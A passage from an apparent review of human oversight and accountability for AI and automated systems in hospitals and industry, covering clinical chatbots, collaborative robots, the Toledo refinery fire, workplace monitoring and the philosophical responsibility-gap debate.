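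The researchers used the times at which nurses signed reports to estimate that each patient required 8.9 minutes of nursing work, including call transcript review and callbacks. Nurses reported that the usual procedure took 20 minutes. El Arab and colleagues doubt that this shows a reduction in total workload. The estimate excluded gaps of 40 minutes or more between signatures, nobody observed when tasks began and ended, and no comparison group received the usual calls during the same period.

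*Voice AI supports pre procedural cardiac calls*, a trade summary of the study, states that nurses "retained responsibility for review, escalation and report verification". These are tasks, and the summary does not make the nurse or anyone else accountable to a patient who arrives wrongly prepared. El Arab and colleagues similarly note that a signature documents a checkpoint but does not show that the person signing had the information, time and practical ability to interrupt or correct the process. The calls have the most clearly described human review of any system in this section, but the oversight is still implicit, with two of the four questions answered. The published accounts give the nurse no ethical matters to judge, except any contained in the escalation criteria, and do not name anyone who is answerable after harm.

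### A chatbot that writes the referral

PreA is a chatbot, built on a large language model (LLM), that interviews patients before they see a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of PreA at two hospitals in western China, where many patients go to a specialist without a referral. The patient, or a family member, answers questions by voice or text for about three and a half minutes. PreA then generates one to three possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each, and writes a report for the specialist to read immediately before the consultation. The report contains the patient's history and symptoms, suggested tests, preliminary diagnoses and treatment recommendations.

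The trial randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it. The analysis included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after patients had used PreA alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists also rated PreA's reports much more useful for coordinating care than the usual ones, which in the trial gave only the patient's age and sex.

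Specialists kept all authority over diagnosis, tests and treatment, and could disregard the report. They spent an average of 15 seconds reading it, which may be enough for a short summary but leaves little time to question a list of diagnoses and the evidence for each. Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists were simply copying PreA. A classifier could hardly distinguish the clinical notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not, and they take this as strong evidence against direct copying.

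In a later comparison, PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's notes in 66.7% of cases. Across history, diagnosis and tests, the two disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and in most of the rest the specialist had left that part of the note blank. The agreement is hard to interpret because PreA may have been right, the specialist may have followed it, or both. Where the note is blank, there is no written record to show how the specialist reached a decision, with or without PreA.

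Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can operate autonomously, because patients who used it alone did about as well as those who had help from staff. El Arab and colleagues object that finding no difference between two groups does not show they are equivalent, unless the researchers decide beforehand how small a difference would count as equivalent and then test for it. The trial also measured consultation time, communication and coordination, but not diagnostic safety. People supervise such a system mainly to catch dangerous mistakes, so a trial that does not count those mistakes cannot show that supervision is unnecessary. The staff who helped patients had no defined role in reviewing or overriding PreA, so the trial could not test that role either.

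Before the trial, PreA went through something close to ethical oversight. Patients, caregivers, community health workers, physicians and nurses from 11 provinces tried to provoke bad answers, and a panel that included a graduate student with training in AI ethics gave feedback aimed at reducing harmful or biased output. These ethical concerns were clearly stated, but they applied to the design stage. No one has stated that the specialist who reads the report should look for bias or harm. PreA's oversight during use is implicit, with answers to two of the four questions.

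PreA is not among the 13 reports that met all three criteria for agentic behaviour, possibly because it sends every report to a specialist and the reviewers do not count a handover that happens in every case. The classification has little to do with risk, since PreA proposes diagnoses while the phone system classed as agentic mainly reads out instructions.

In another study in the review by El Arab and colleagues, an AI system generated questions for patients with dizziness or balance problems, and nurses read the questions aloud and typed in standardised versions of the answers. The nurses were strictly in the loop, since the system could not proceed without them, but they had almost nothing to judge. Their job was closer to the "simple amplifier" of 1950s missile engineering than to oversight. Specialists made their own diagnoses without seeing the system's output, which protected patients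 from its errors during the study. The system's first choice matched the specialists' diagnosis in 140 of 176 cases, and the misses included conditions that need prompt treatment. A hospital that adopted the system would presumably show its specialists the output, and so lose that protection.

### Systems that act without review of each case

In the second live agentic system, a chatbot named SSPEC answered patients' questions at an outpatient reception. Patients mostly talked to the chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the system detected an uncertain answer. The nurse could review or change the answer immediately. Among the 2,164 patients analysed in a randomised trial, average satisfaction was 3.91 with the nurse and chatbot together and 3.39 with nurses alone. Patients helped by both also had to repeat questions less often.

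This arrangement saves the nurse's attention by letting the program select what she sees. Reviewing the answers afterward, the researchers identified 40 that were uncertain or potentially harmful. The system had flagged 34 and missed six. The nurse had full power over the flagged answers, but even a more skilled or conscientious nurse would not have caught the other six unless she happened to overhear the conversation.

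Flagged and unflagged answers need separate codes. Oversight of a flagged answer is implicit, because a nurse reviews it and can change it, but the trial does not establish who is responsible for the result. A generous coder might add that the nurse judges harm, since the flag exists partly to catch harmful answers. By design, no one reviews individual unflagged answers. Somebody must have set the level of uncertainty at which the system calls a nurse, which was a kind of anticipatory oversight, but the trial does not report who did so or whether anyone can change the level after a missed answer.

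The table compares the systems described so far. It has no column for ethical matters because SSPEC's flag for harmful answers would be almost the only entry.

| System | Who reviews, and when | What the reviewer can do | Who answers after harm | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader for head scans | Radiologist, before the report | Reject any mark | Presumably the radiologist | Implicit |
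| Sepsis alert | Staff who receive the alert, before treatment | Decline to start the protocol | Not stated | Implicit |
| Coding drafts | Documentation specialist, before sign-off | Correct or reject codes | The specialist, for accuracy | Implicit |
| Calls before heart procedures | Registered nurse, after each call | Phone the patient back; handle concerns | Not stated | Implicit |
| PreA referral reports | Specialist, before the consultation | Disregard the report | Not stated | Implicit |
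| SSPEC, flagged answers | Nurse, immediately | Change the answer | Not stated | Implicit |
| SSPEC, unflagged answers | Nobody, unless a nurse overhears | Nothing | Not stated | Absent |

Patients who use chatbots at home are further from a nurse than patients who use SSPEC. In *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 reports on conversational AI that offers psychological support to people with cancer. Fifteen reports (62.5%) described some human or expert oversight. This broad category includes professionals who helped to write the content, experts who checked its accuracy, people who reviewed responses, staff who monitored conversations live, and arrangements for referring patients to a clinician. Shen and colleagues warn that the figure does not mean that clinicians were monitoring 15 systems.

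The difference matters most when a patient is in danger. If someone tells a chatbot that she no longer wants to live, an oncologist's check of its content months earlier may have improved the reply, but it does not bring anyone to help her. Only eight of the 24 reports described a way to escalate a crisis or refer a high-risk patient. Six set out the limits of the chatbot's role, and three described telling users that they were talking to an AI. Four reported or planned an evaluation of safety or adverse events. By contrast, 22 reported ordinary research ethics procedures.

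Shen and colleagues coded missing information as "not reported", so the other systems may have had safeguards too. Some of the reports were protocols or simulations, and three of the 23 underlying projects had no fixed system in use to monitor. Among the 15, the correct code depends on which function is being assessed. A system with live clinical monitoring has at least implicit oversight of its conversations. A content check before launch covers only the material, so if a system has no other safeguard, oversight of its conversations is unreported unless the paper states that nobody monitors them.

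### When one system affects many patients

In an intensive care unit, a decision about one patient can affect the care of others. Freyer and colleagues therefore classify intensive-care AI by the range of tasks a system performs and the number of patients it acts on at once. Their simplest class covers narrow tools for single patients, such as Sepsis ImmunoScore, which predicts a patient's risk of sepsis. The next class covers narrow tools that work across patients, such as the CLEWICU System, which uses data from the unit to predict which patients will become unstable and which are at low risk.

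Freyer and colleagues assign both classes the same form of oversight, use on demand with a human in the loop. But the second class raises a question of fairness that the first does not. They describe a hypothetical program that ranks every patient in the unit by the risk of getting worse over the next six hours, so that staff know whom to visit first. It recommends no treatment, and a physician can ignore it. But a physician who moves one patient up the list moves others down. To judge whether the ranking is fair, someone has to check the whole list over time to see whether some kinds of patient regularly end up near the bottom.

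A bedside nurse who cares for two patients can tell that one of them looks worse than the ranking suggests, but cannot easily tell that the program underrates, say, older patients throughout the unit. Explicit oversight of such a system would need a second reviewer to judge the ranking rule itself, someone who can see results for all patients and can change or suspend the ranking. The nurse would still correct individual cases. The table of devices in the article by Freyer and colleagues gives the intended use of each product, including CLEWICU, but does not describe how any particular hospital supervises it.

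The last class that Freyer and colleagues describe consists of systems that coordinate other systems. Such a program would collect data from bedside devices and health records, activate whichever decision-support tool seemed appropriate, notify the team, start diagnostic steps such as imaging, and document all of this automatically. Freyer and colleagues found no approved product of this kind. They also found none approved for intensive care in the two preceding classes, which cover broad, multipurpose AI. They expect that a coordinating system would need considerable autonomy to be useful, with people making only highly critical decisions. Some versions could run with no human in or on the loop.

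Clinical systems that act with little supervision need a different kind of oversight. If a program orders a scan, interprets the result and alerts the team without a person approving each step, an early mistake can pass through several steps before anyone has a chance to notice it. Freyer and colleagues ask for clear boundaries of authority, continuous monitoring and actions that are easy to reverse. The last condition limits what a hospital could safely hand over to a program, because staff can cancel an order for a scan but can't take back a drug that the patient has received.

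Freyer and colleagues also discuss "agentic oversight", in which a second AI system supervises the first and could catch errors faster than a person. This would not count as ethical oversight by itself, because no person takes part, but it could give human overseers better information. Freyer and colleagues want failures of the supervising system to be traceable, with clear responsibilities, a path for escalation and a way for humans to override it. They expect dividing liability among the manufacturer, hospital and clinician to be highly complex.

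### Accountability in the published studies

Strong and colleagues conclude that researchers often discuss accountability and patient safety but rarely evaluate them. "Often" is relative. Accountability came up in 27 of the 140 studies and patient safety in 31, or about a fifth in each case. The studies also proposed ways to make collaboration safer:

| Proposed measure | Studies (of 140) |
|---|---|
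| Explaining the AI's reasoning to clinicians | 24 |
| Training and introduction for users | 14 |
| Ways to contest or override an output | 11 |
| Governance frameworks with roles, escalation paths and regulatory requirements | 6 |
| Records of when and how AI influenced a decision | 6 |
| Monitoring for declining performance | 6 |

The measures that would help most to make oversight explicit are among the least often proposed. With a stated role and an escalation path, a nurse knows what she may do, and with a record of the AI's influence, someone can explain a decision afterwards. Better explanations of the AI's reasoning, the most popular proposal, can help a clinician judge an output, but they do not establish who has the authority to reject it or who answers for the result. These figures count proposals, so they do not show how many hospitals have adopted any of the measures.

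Papers on clinical prediction models may not describe a human role at all. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Biases in Predictive Models for Cancer Diagnosis* (Smiley, Reategui-Rivera et al., 2025) examined nine studies from JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics, a journal of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. The society's principles for responsible AI include oversight and human-centred use of the technology. None of the nine studies stated how people should be involved in decisions that use the model, stated that a professional would check and approve a result before a clinical decision, or reported whether users had been trained to interpret the results.

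Nine papers from one journal are a small sample, and a model in development may have no users yet, so the correct code is "unreported". The missing information still matters in practice, because how many false alarms are acceptable from a cancer model depends on what happens after a positive result. If a specialist reviews every positive result, a sensitive model with many false alarms may be acceptable. The same model could seriously harm patients if each positive result led straight to a biopsy. Smiley and colleagues found good performance figures in most of the studies, but a hospital could not tell from those figures alone which arrangement the model would need.

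El Arab and colleagues looked for studies of what happens after something goes wrong. The 28 reports they reviewed included no comparison of accountability arrangements, and no evaluation of how an organisation responded to an AI-related error or provided redress. They recommend that organisations decide, before introducing a system, who can approve its use, change the limits of its task, suspend it, investigate incidents, notify the people affected and arrange a remedy. They also worry that nurses could have to answer for outputs they lack the information or authority to control. They present this as a concern arising from their analysis, since no study in the review demonstrated it.

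SSPEC failed to flag six answers, which researchers found only by looking back. The trial did not record adverse events as they occurred or follow patients afterwards, so its results cannot show whether any of those answers led to harm.

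## How is oversight arranged in industrial systems?

Factories supervised dangerous machines long before they used AI, and most industrial oversight still follows the methods of safety engineering. Before a machine runs, engineers carry out a risk assessment. They list the ways it could injure someone, estimate how likely and how severe each injury would be, and reduce the risk, first by changing the design, then by adding guards and sensors, and finally by warning users. A protective stop halts the machine when, for example, somebody steps too close. In larger plants, operators supervise the process from a control room, where alarms sound when a temperature, pressure or level leaves its normal range.

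Engineers developed these methods to prevent accidents, and the methods usually specify who or what can stop a machine that endangers somebody. They give much less guidance on whether a camera should watch a worker all day, how fast a robot may make people work, or whether a scheduling program distributes heavy jobs fairly. A machine can therefore have carefully documented oversight of injury and no stated oversight of anything else.

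### A robot that shares a workspace

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot's manufacturer, and its second covers the integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a working installation. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions. Both editions treat a robot by itself as "partly completed machinery" that becomes a working system only through integration. An arm that is harmless when empty may be dangerous when it holds a blade, and its manufacturer cannot know what a customer will attach. The 2025 edition defines a "collaborative application" and a "collaborative task", which makes collaboration a feature of how people use the arm.

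The safeguards for a shared workspace take shape in this order:

1. The manufacturer builds safety functions into the robot and documents them.
2. The integrator assesses the risks of the whole application, including misuse that one can reasonably foresee. A worker who reaches in to free a jammed part without stopping the robot would be an example.
3. The integrator sets the robot's limits. The robot may have to keep a certain distance from people or, where contact is possible, stay below set values of force, pressure and speed. A technical specification from 2016, ISO/TS 15066, introduced these values, and the 2025 edition partly incorporates it.
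4. During work, sensors stop the robot if a person comes too close. A worker can also press an emergency stop.

In Baum and Laux's terms, most of this is anticipatory oversight. When a sensor stops the arm, nobody is overseeing it, because engineers set the stopping distance months earlier. Only the emergency stop gives a person synchronous power. Preset limits work even when the worker is tired or looking elsewhere, which is an advantage over the nurse's alert, but they have to stay as the integrator set them. Many robots are now networked, so an intruder might change the limits, and the 2025 edition adds requirements on cybersecurity and unauthorised access.

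If a factory describes its oversight only by saying that the robot complies with ISO 10218, the oversight is coded as implicit. The harm in question is clearly injury, and there is a way to stop the machine, but the description does not name anyone who reviews the robot's behaviour or answers to an injured worker.

How fast people should work is a separate decision. *Human-centered industry 5.0 technologies for occupational risk reduction* (Risco-Ojeda, Moreno-Rojo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test of collaborative robots whose workload management adapted to the individual worker. The average task time fell by about a fifth, from 11.91 to 9.46 seconds, while heart rate rose from 78.49 to 82.10 beats per minute. The paper suggests that such a system can respond to the worker and to production needs at once, but the results may show only that people worked faster and had slightly higher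 heart rates. A rise of under four beats may well be harmless, but someone has to judge whether that pace is acceptable for a whole shift. The summary does not report who set the pace or whether the worker could slow the robot down.

Allocating tasks raises a similar problem. In another study they summarise, an optimisation program gave 47% of the operations to collaborative robots and rotated the remaining jobs to balance the workers' physical load. The study also reported lower energy expenditure. Such a program needs a measure of a fair share. Physical load is a sensible one, but equal loads can still be unfair to a worker with a bad knee. Here, too, the summary does not report who chose the measure or who could make an exception, and the code is unreported.

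### A refinery control room

In a refinery, the material is inside pipes and vessels, so people know its condition mainly from instruments. Board operators sit at screens in the control room and open or close valves remotely. They talk by radio to field operators, who work at the equipment. The control system keeps the process near its targets automatically. When it can't, alarms sound and the operators have to find the cause. Written procedures cover the common situations, and supervisors make some of the larger decisions.

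*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) separates oversight from transparency, which means that an operator can see and understand what the system is doing. Oversight adds "the authority and capability to intervene", to reverse faulty decisions and to adjust the system. An operator with transparency alone could watch an accident develop without being able to prevent it. The paper analyses 12 articles, many of them about cars and ships, found by searching an existing collection of literature on safety-critical industries for the word "oversight". It states that this was not a systematic review of the subject.

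Ethical judgement appears in only a few places in Saghafian and colleagues' account. In one of the 12 articles, operators are expected to weigh the political and ethical consequences of their own actions and the automation's, on top of their other work. Another calls for ethical oversight so that people can override a machine's decisions. Neither idea includes guidance on which harms or unfairness an operator should look for. Saghafian and colleagues also warn that operators will bear responsibility for the consequences even as their involvement and understanding shrink. They argue for this but have not measured it.

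An accident in Ohio shows how oversight can fail in a control room where operators did have the power to act. On 20 September 2022, two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, died in a fire at a refinery that BP operated near Toledo. The official investigation is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). It concerns conventional process control, not AI. The events unfolded as follows:

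1. A leak that morning led to the shutdown of several units, and the rest of the refinery kept running in an unusual configuration.
2. A board operator opened a closed valve. This sent naphtha, a flammable liquid made from crude oil, to a tower that was handling only vapour at the time.
3. The tower overflowed through a bypass line into a drum that normally held only fuel gas.
4. The drum filled and overflowed into the pipes that feed the furnaces and boilers. Over the radio, a board operator directed the field operators to drain it.
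5. The two men, draining the drum as fast as they could, released naphtha onto the ground. It formed a vapour cloud, which ignited at about 6:46 p.m.

In the 12 hours before the fire, the system recorded 3,712 alarms, about 52 every ten minutes. These went to several board operators, but the Board says a person cannot respond effectively to an average of far more than ten alarms in ten minutes. It concluded that with fewer alarms, the night-shift operators might have noticed where the naphtha was going and stopped the flow.

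The refinery had considered this kind of overflow, and its hazard studies listed human intervention as one of the safeguards against liquid passing from the tower to the drum. But it had no procedure or written instructions for operators who found a high liquid level in the drum, and it had not adequately considered the danger of draining flammable liquid from it.

Oversight of the drum was implicit under the four questions. The operators were the reviewers, and their task was to prevent harm from an overflow. But the refinery had not specified when and how they should step in, and the Board's summary does not identify anyone accountable to those harmed.

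The Board's list of contributing factors includes the refinery's failure to shut down, or to switch to a holding mode, "through the use of Stop Work Authority or otherwise". Stop-work authority lets employees halt work they believe is unsafe. The Board recommended a policy that clearly gives employees this authority, with detailed procedures and regular training in its use. It also asked for guidance on recognising when an abnormal situation is becoming too difficult to manage. Operators need this guidance because they deal with one problem after another, each of which may look manageable by itself, and there is no single obvious moment to shut down.

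### How the investigators assigned responsibility

In its statement of the cause, the Board says that operators opened valves and removed a flange on the pressurised drum, which released naphtha directly to the ground. It lists the refinery's failures separately, as contributing factors: weak safeguards that led to "an over-reliance on human intervention", the failure to shut down, poor policies for abnormal situations, the flood of alarms, and the failure to learn from earlier incidents.

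The statement of cause accurately describes the last physical step, which an investigator has good reason to record precisely. But anyone who read only that statement could conclude that the two men who died were to blame. They were following an instruction to drain the drum, during an upset that had started elsewhere in the plant. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to a similar dispute over blaming operators for the failings of the system around them.

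The Board, however, addressed its recommendations to organizations rather than individual operators. Four went to the refinery's current owner. The other three went to publishers of industry standards, two to the American Petroleum Institute and one to the International Society of Automation. For example, the Board asked the refinery to prevent overfilling with engineered controls that "do not rely solely on human intervention".

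The refinery has since revised its alarm policy, and the new policy is an example of asynchronous oversight. The refinery now analyses alarm floods daily and monthly and tracks the consoles that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes. Staff review each case and identify a remedy. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has closed the recommendation.

The Board provides one part of accountability, a public explanation of accidents. It also recommends changes, but it cannot punish anyone, and US law forbids the use of its findings in a suit for damages, so it leaves compensation to others.

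### Three Industry 5.0 systems

Industry 5.0 is the European Commission's term for production that aims to be human-centric, sustainable and resilient. *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs* (Krause, Paulheim and colleagues, 2024) describes three systems from a European manufacturing project, each at a different industrial partner. The project aimed to find out how people can help AI when conditions change or data are missing.

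| Use case | What the AI does | What people can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Quality inspection in injection moulding | Checks parts by camera and calls an operator for rejected or doubtful ones | Whether a part is acceptable; the operator can veto the AI |
| Adjustment of moulding machines for the car industry | Connects defects with possible causes and recommends settings | Which cause to accept and how to adjust the machine |
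| Posture monitoring during the milling of large metal parts | Films workers for the whole shift and scores their risk of injury | Workers can correct the assessment; workers and managers can change the task |

Krause and colleagues present the inspection system as their example of human oversight in sensitive situations, where the AI cannot be trusted enough and a person's understanding of the context is needed. The operator sees a request on a screen, checks the part and gives feedback, which the AI learns from. The operator has a clear power to overrule the AI but judges only whether the part is good, so oversight of these parts is implicit. Krause and colleagues do not describe a check on parts that the AI passes with confidence. If such a part is faulty, the operator may never see it, just as the nurse never saw the six harmful or uncertain answers that the SSPEC chatbot failed to flag.

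Adjusting a moulding machine normally depends on experience. Operators look at the type of defect and its position on the part, form a hypothesis about the cause and choose an adjustment. The second system combines their knowledge with company protocols for adjusting the machine and a company analysis of how the process can fail and with what effects. It then guides the operator through the diagnosis. Krause and colleagues do not describe the system changing settings by itself, so the operator presumably makes the final choice. This oversight is also implicit. The operator may be the best person to judge a setting, but the researchers do not mention any harm or unfairness that the operator should consider, or anyone responsible for a bad adjustment.

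In the third system, the AI assesses the workers. The partner company makes wind turbine components, and its workers mill large metal parts, which can strain muscles and joints. Previously, a company might have invited health and safety experts to watch the work for one or more days and write a report. Now high-definition cameras record workers' postures and movements throughout the shift, and the system scores them, for example with the standard Rapid Entire Body Assessment method. It reports the risks to the shift managers, who can discuss them at a daily improvement meeting.

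This arrangement addresses more of the ethical question than the other two because it exists to prevent a specific harm. It is also clear who the reviewers are. However, the account does not state whether managers must act on a high score, or who is responsible if they ignore one and the worker is injured, so oversight of injury risk is implicit.

The system films workers all day, and Krause and colleagues point out that it processes health and biometric data, for which European data protection law has stricter rules. The employer needs a legal basis, must tell workers what it collects and why, and may process only relevant data. Oversight of the monitoring is implicit because it rests on these general duties. Krause and colleagues do not report what legal basis the company used, whether workers agreed, whether anyone could decline, or whether managers could also use the recordings to judge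 performance. Workers who can correct a posture score have some power over the accuracy of the assessment, but this does not allow them to refuse it.

The project also tried to make roles readable by a computer using a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links, such as one between a worker and an inspection they carry out. Krause and colleagues wanted to encode the rule that the worker who requests an AI quality assessment must also act on it. OWL, the common language for such graphs, could not require the same person to perform two steps in one run of the process. They could meet the rule by storing the planned process and each actual run as separate linked records. This would give an investigator a record of who did what, though their graph does not automatically check that the records are logically correct.

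### Who judges the pace of warehouse work?

Amazon's French warehouses show what can happen when an employer's general duty is the main safeguard. Workers there use handheld scanners, which record each item they store. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million over its use of the scanner data. Managers did not need every detail from the scanners over the past month to schedule, assess and train staff, according to *Employee monitoring*, a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website.

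One indicator flagged any item that a worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. According to the transport news site trans.info, the CNIL found this excessive, along with keeping all the data and statistics on every employee and temporary worker for 31 days. It accepted that a business of this kind needs some monitoring.

In December 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut Amazon's fine to €15 million and found some of the real-time productivity tracking lawful. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the court still saw "serious negligence" in how long Amazon had kept such large volumes of data. Amazon did not contest several other breaches, including a failure to inform temporary workers properly.

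Oversight of the scanner indicators was implicit by the same test used for the milling workers. The company had a legal duty to limit its monitoring, but these published accounts do not identify anyone inside it who judged whether 1.25 seconds was a fair limit. The regulator and the court later made such judgements and partly disagreed. Without stated criteria, a shift manager could hardly have settled the matter alone, and a worker would have had even less basis to object.

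### What researchers measured

Research on these technologies focuses on their physical effects. Risco-Ojeda and colleagues selected 78 studies from 2,382 records, all published between 2021 and 2026 and most of them in manufacturing. The studies measured posture, muscle activity, fatigue, stress, mental workload and production time. In one, a program that planned tasks around a simulated worker's fatigue lowered the maximum fatigue score from 0.89 to 0.38. In another, a wearable heart monitor combined with a neural network detected stress with 88.4% accuracy.

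Adding technology did not always improve results. In an automotive assembly study, a collaborative robot reduced cycle time by 7%, but combining it with an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that supports the body, increased cycle time by 17%. Risco-Ojeda and colleagues rated 18 of the 78 studies at high risk of bias, in each case because of the experimental setting. They caution that laboratory tests and short trials provide little evidence about lasting benefits on a factory floor.

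The reviewers recorded the technology, the risk it addressed, its "human-centered function", the measurements and the conditions for using it. Their list had no item for oversight, workers' consent or responsibility after harm, so all three should be coded as "unreported" across the 78 studies. The original papers may well describe consent, at least from the people who took part in the experiments, but the review does not show how many do.

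Risco-Ojeda and colleagues name privacy among their review's general principles and priorities for future research. They also warn that continuous monitoring may raise concerns about privacy, perceived surveillance and workers' autonomy, especially when employers use the data mainly to control productivity. Better sensors do not reduce this risk. A manager could use an accurate stress detector to decide who needs a break or whose contract to end, and the 88.4% figure would be the same in either case.

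Readers cannot tell from the term "human-centric" which of these uses to expect. In *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, Khan, Tumrani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 publications. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a machine, process or person, updated with live data. Khan and colleagues object that people often call such systems human-centric without showing any measurable benefit to workers. Under their definition, a human-centric system must meet six criteria. One is that workers have "appropriate rights" to understand, correct, question, reject or override consequential decisions.

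This would fill part of the gap in the milling example, since a worker could challenge the use of a score as well as its accuracy. But the word "appropriate" leaves much to the employer, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the criteria as an industry standard. *Trust by Design* (Merchán-Cruz, Gabelaia and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes that a person must confirm critical actions, and that companies track incidents and how often people override the system. The paper illustrates these measures with scenarios but does not test whether they protect workers. A low override rate would be hard to interpret by itself, because workers may agree with the system or be afraid to contradict it.

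### Factory and clinic

The overseer in a clinic is usually a licensed professional who acts for an individual patient. In a factory, the employer chooses the system, sets the production targets and pays the overseer. The people at risk are often the employer's workers.

| | Clinic | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reviewer | Nurse, physician or other professional | Operator or shift manager, within limits set by engineers |
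| Person at risk | The patient | The worker, who may also be the reviewer |
| Basis for refusing | Professional duty to the patient | Safety rules and the employer's stop-work policy |
| Organisations involved | Developer and hospital | Manufacturer, integrator and employer |

A professional licence gives its holder a reason to object that is independent of the employer. Adam Hart could base his refusal to give fluids on his duty to the patient. A board operator who wants to shut down a refinery unit depends much more on company policy, and the company loses money during the shutdown. A clear written right to stop work therefore matters more in industry. The contrast has limits, since nurses are employees too, and Hart's charge nurse repeated the instruction after he objected.

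The integrator makes it harder to identify who is responsible than in most of the clinical examples. If a robot's speed limit proves too high, the manufacturer can say that it sold only an arm, and the employer can say that it bought a finished installation. Workers may not know that an integrator exists. A patient at least knows which hospital to approach, even if the hospital then blames the developer.

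Workers meet every day, so they can notice when the same two people always get the heaviest loads. A patient near the bottom of an intensive-care ranking has no similar way to compare their case with other patients'. Workers may also have a union to take up the complaint. At the Toledo refinery, the United Steelworkers represented about 355 of the 588 employees. A union could negotiate the purpose of a monitoring system before the employer installs it, provided that the employer discloses what the system records.

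Industry also has a stronger tradition of investigating accidents in public. El Arab and colleagues found no study of how a healthcare organisation responded to an AI-related error, whereas the Chemical Safety Board traced the events of the Toledo accident across a whole day and followed up on its recommendations. But the Board investigates chemical releases that kill or seriously injure someone or cause substantial property damage, not harms such as a worker losing a job because of an unfair productivity score.

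## Who is responsible when a machine shapes the decision?

Most published accounts of clinical and industrial systems do not identify anyone who is accountable for harm. A hospital or factory could often correct this by naming someone. However, some philosophers think that when a machine learns, there may be nobody it would be fair to hold accountable, a problem they call a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

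Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. Spelled out for a hospital or factory, the argument runs like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The user of a learning machine lacks control, knowledge or both.
3. The developer lacks them too, because the machine's behaviour changes after it leaves the workshop.
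4. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the machine, can predict its behaviour no better than the developer can.
5. The machine cannot be responsible in their place, so no one is responsible.

Matthias argues that a manual passes control of a device from the manufacturer to the operator, because it lets the operator predict what the device will do in normal use. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. No manual can list what a machine will do if the machine keeps learning. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line in a conventional program, but a neural network stores what it has learned as many numbers that nobody can read directly. If it also learns by trial and error while in use, some errors are unavoidable.

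Matthias's medical example is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. It is intended for places without a senior pathologist, so no expert can check each result. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but took less care to prevent false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. Matthias thinks the programmer did the best anyone could by favouring the less dangerous kind of error.

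People who argue that machines create a responsibility gap claim that nobody is responsible for some harms. This is a stronger claim than saying that responsibility is hard to divide among several people. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates the difference with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out how much each had contributed.

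### Does the argument hold?

Users may lack control, knowledge or both, depending on the decision. The nurse who worked with the SSPEC reception chatbot had no knowledge of the six uncertain or harmful answers that the system failed to flag, and no control over them, because she never saw them. Adam Hart, who refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert in Nevada, had seen the patient's dialysis catheter and knew the danger, but he had little authority over the treatment. A radiologist with 20 seconds for each report has the authority to refuse to sign but not the time to work out when to refuse. In all three cases, much of the obstacle comes from how the work is organised, which people can change.

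Developers and deployers cannot foresee each error, but they can often foresee how many there will be. The hospital at UC San Diego could not have known which patients its sepsis alert would miss, but it set the alert's threshold knowing roughly what share of cases would be missed. Matthias anticipates this argument and answers that a figure for how well most elevators perform does not settle who is responsible, because it is no guarantee against errors. That is a fair point about a particular missed patient, but people can also be responsible for exposing others to a known risk, as a speeding driver is before hitting anyone. The Cambridge chapter adds that developers of unpredictable systems have a duty to think even more carefully about possible harm, and are open to blame if they neglect it.

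The decision to deploy a system is the one that somebody most plausibly controlled. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, call an organisation's decision to bring AI into its existing structures "the decisive moment", and point out that AI never authorises its own introduction. Matthias allows in his footnotes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky elevator without adequate warnings. He also thinks that modern societies cannot do without learning machines, which would leave little choice about deploying them. This may be true of society as a whole, but a particular hospital can usually keep its old procedure, run a silent trial first or choose a different threshold. Even in a rural clinic without a pathologist, someone decides whether to tell patients that a positive result may be a false alarm.

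Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that at least one kind of responsibility does not require control and foresight. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to shrug and drive on, and the parents may demand an explanation. Kiener concludes that a person is morally answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. If a self-driving lorry hit the child, those who might be answerable would include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. Kiener therefore thinks many people are responsible, and that the practical difficulty is how to deal with so many.

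Kiener's argument is controversial, and he does not present it as conclusive. Many philosophers hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which a pure accident does not. Kiener also changes the question somewhat, because Matthias asked whom it is fair to hold responsible in a sense that includes blame and liability. But an explanation may matter as much as blame to a patient's family, and a hospital can owe them one even if nobody was careless.

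According to the Cambridge chapter, it is absurd at present to hold the machine itself responsible, because praise and punishment make sense only for someone they can affect. The chapter leaves open whether this could change.

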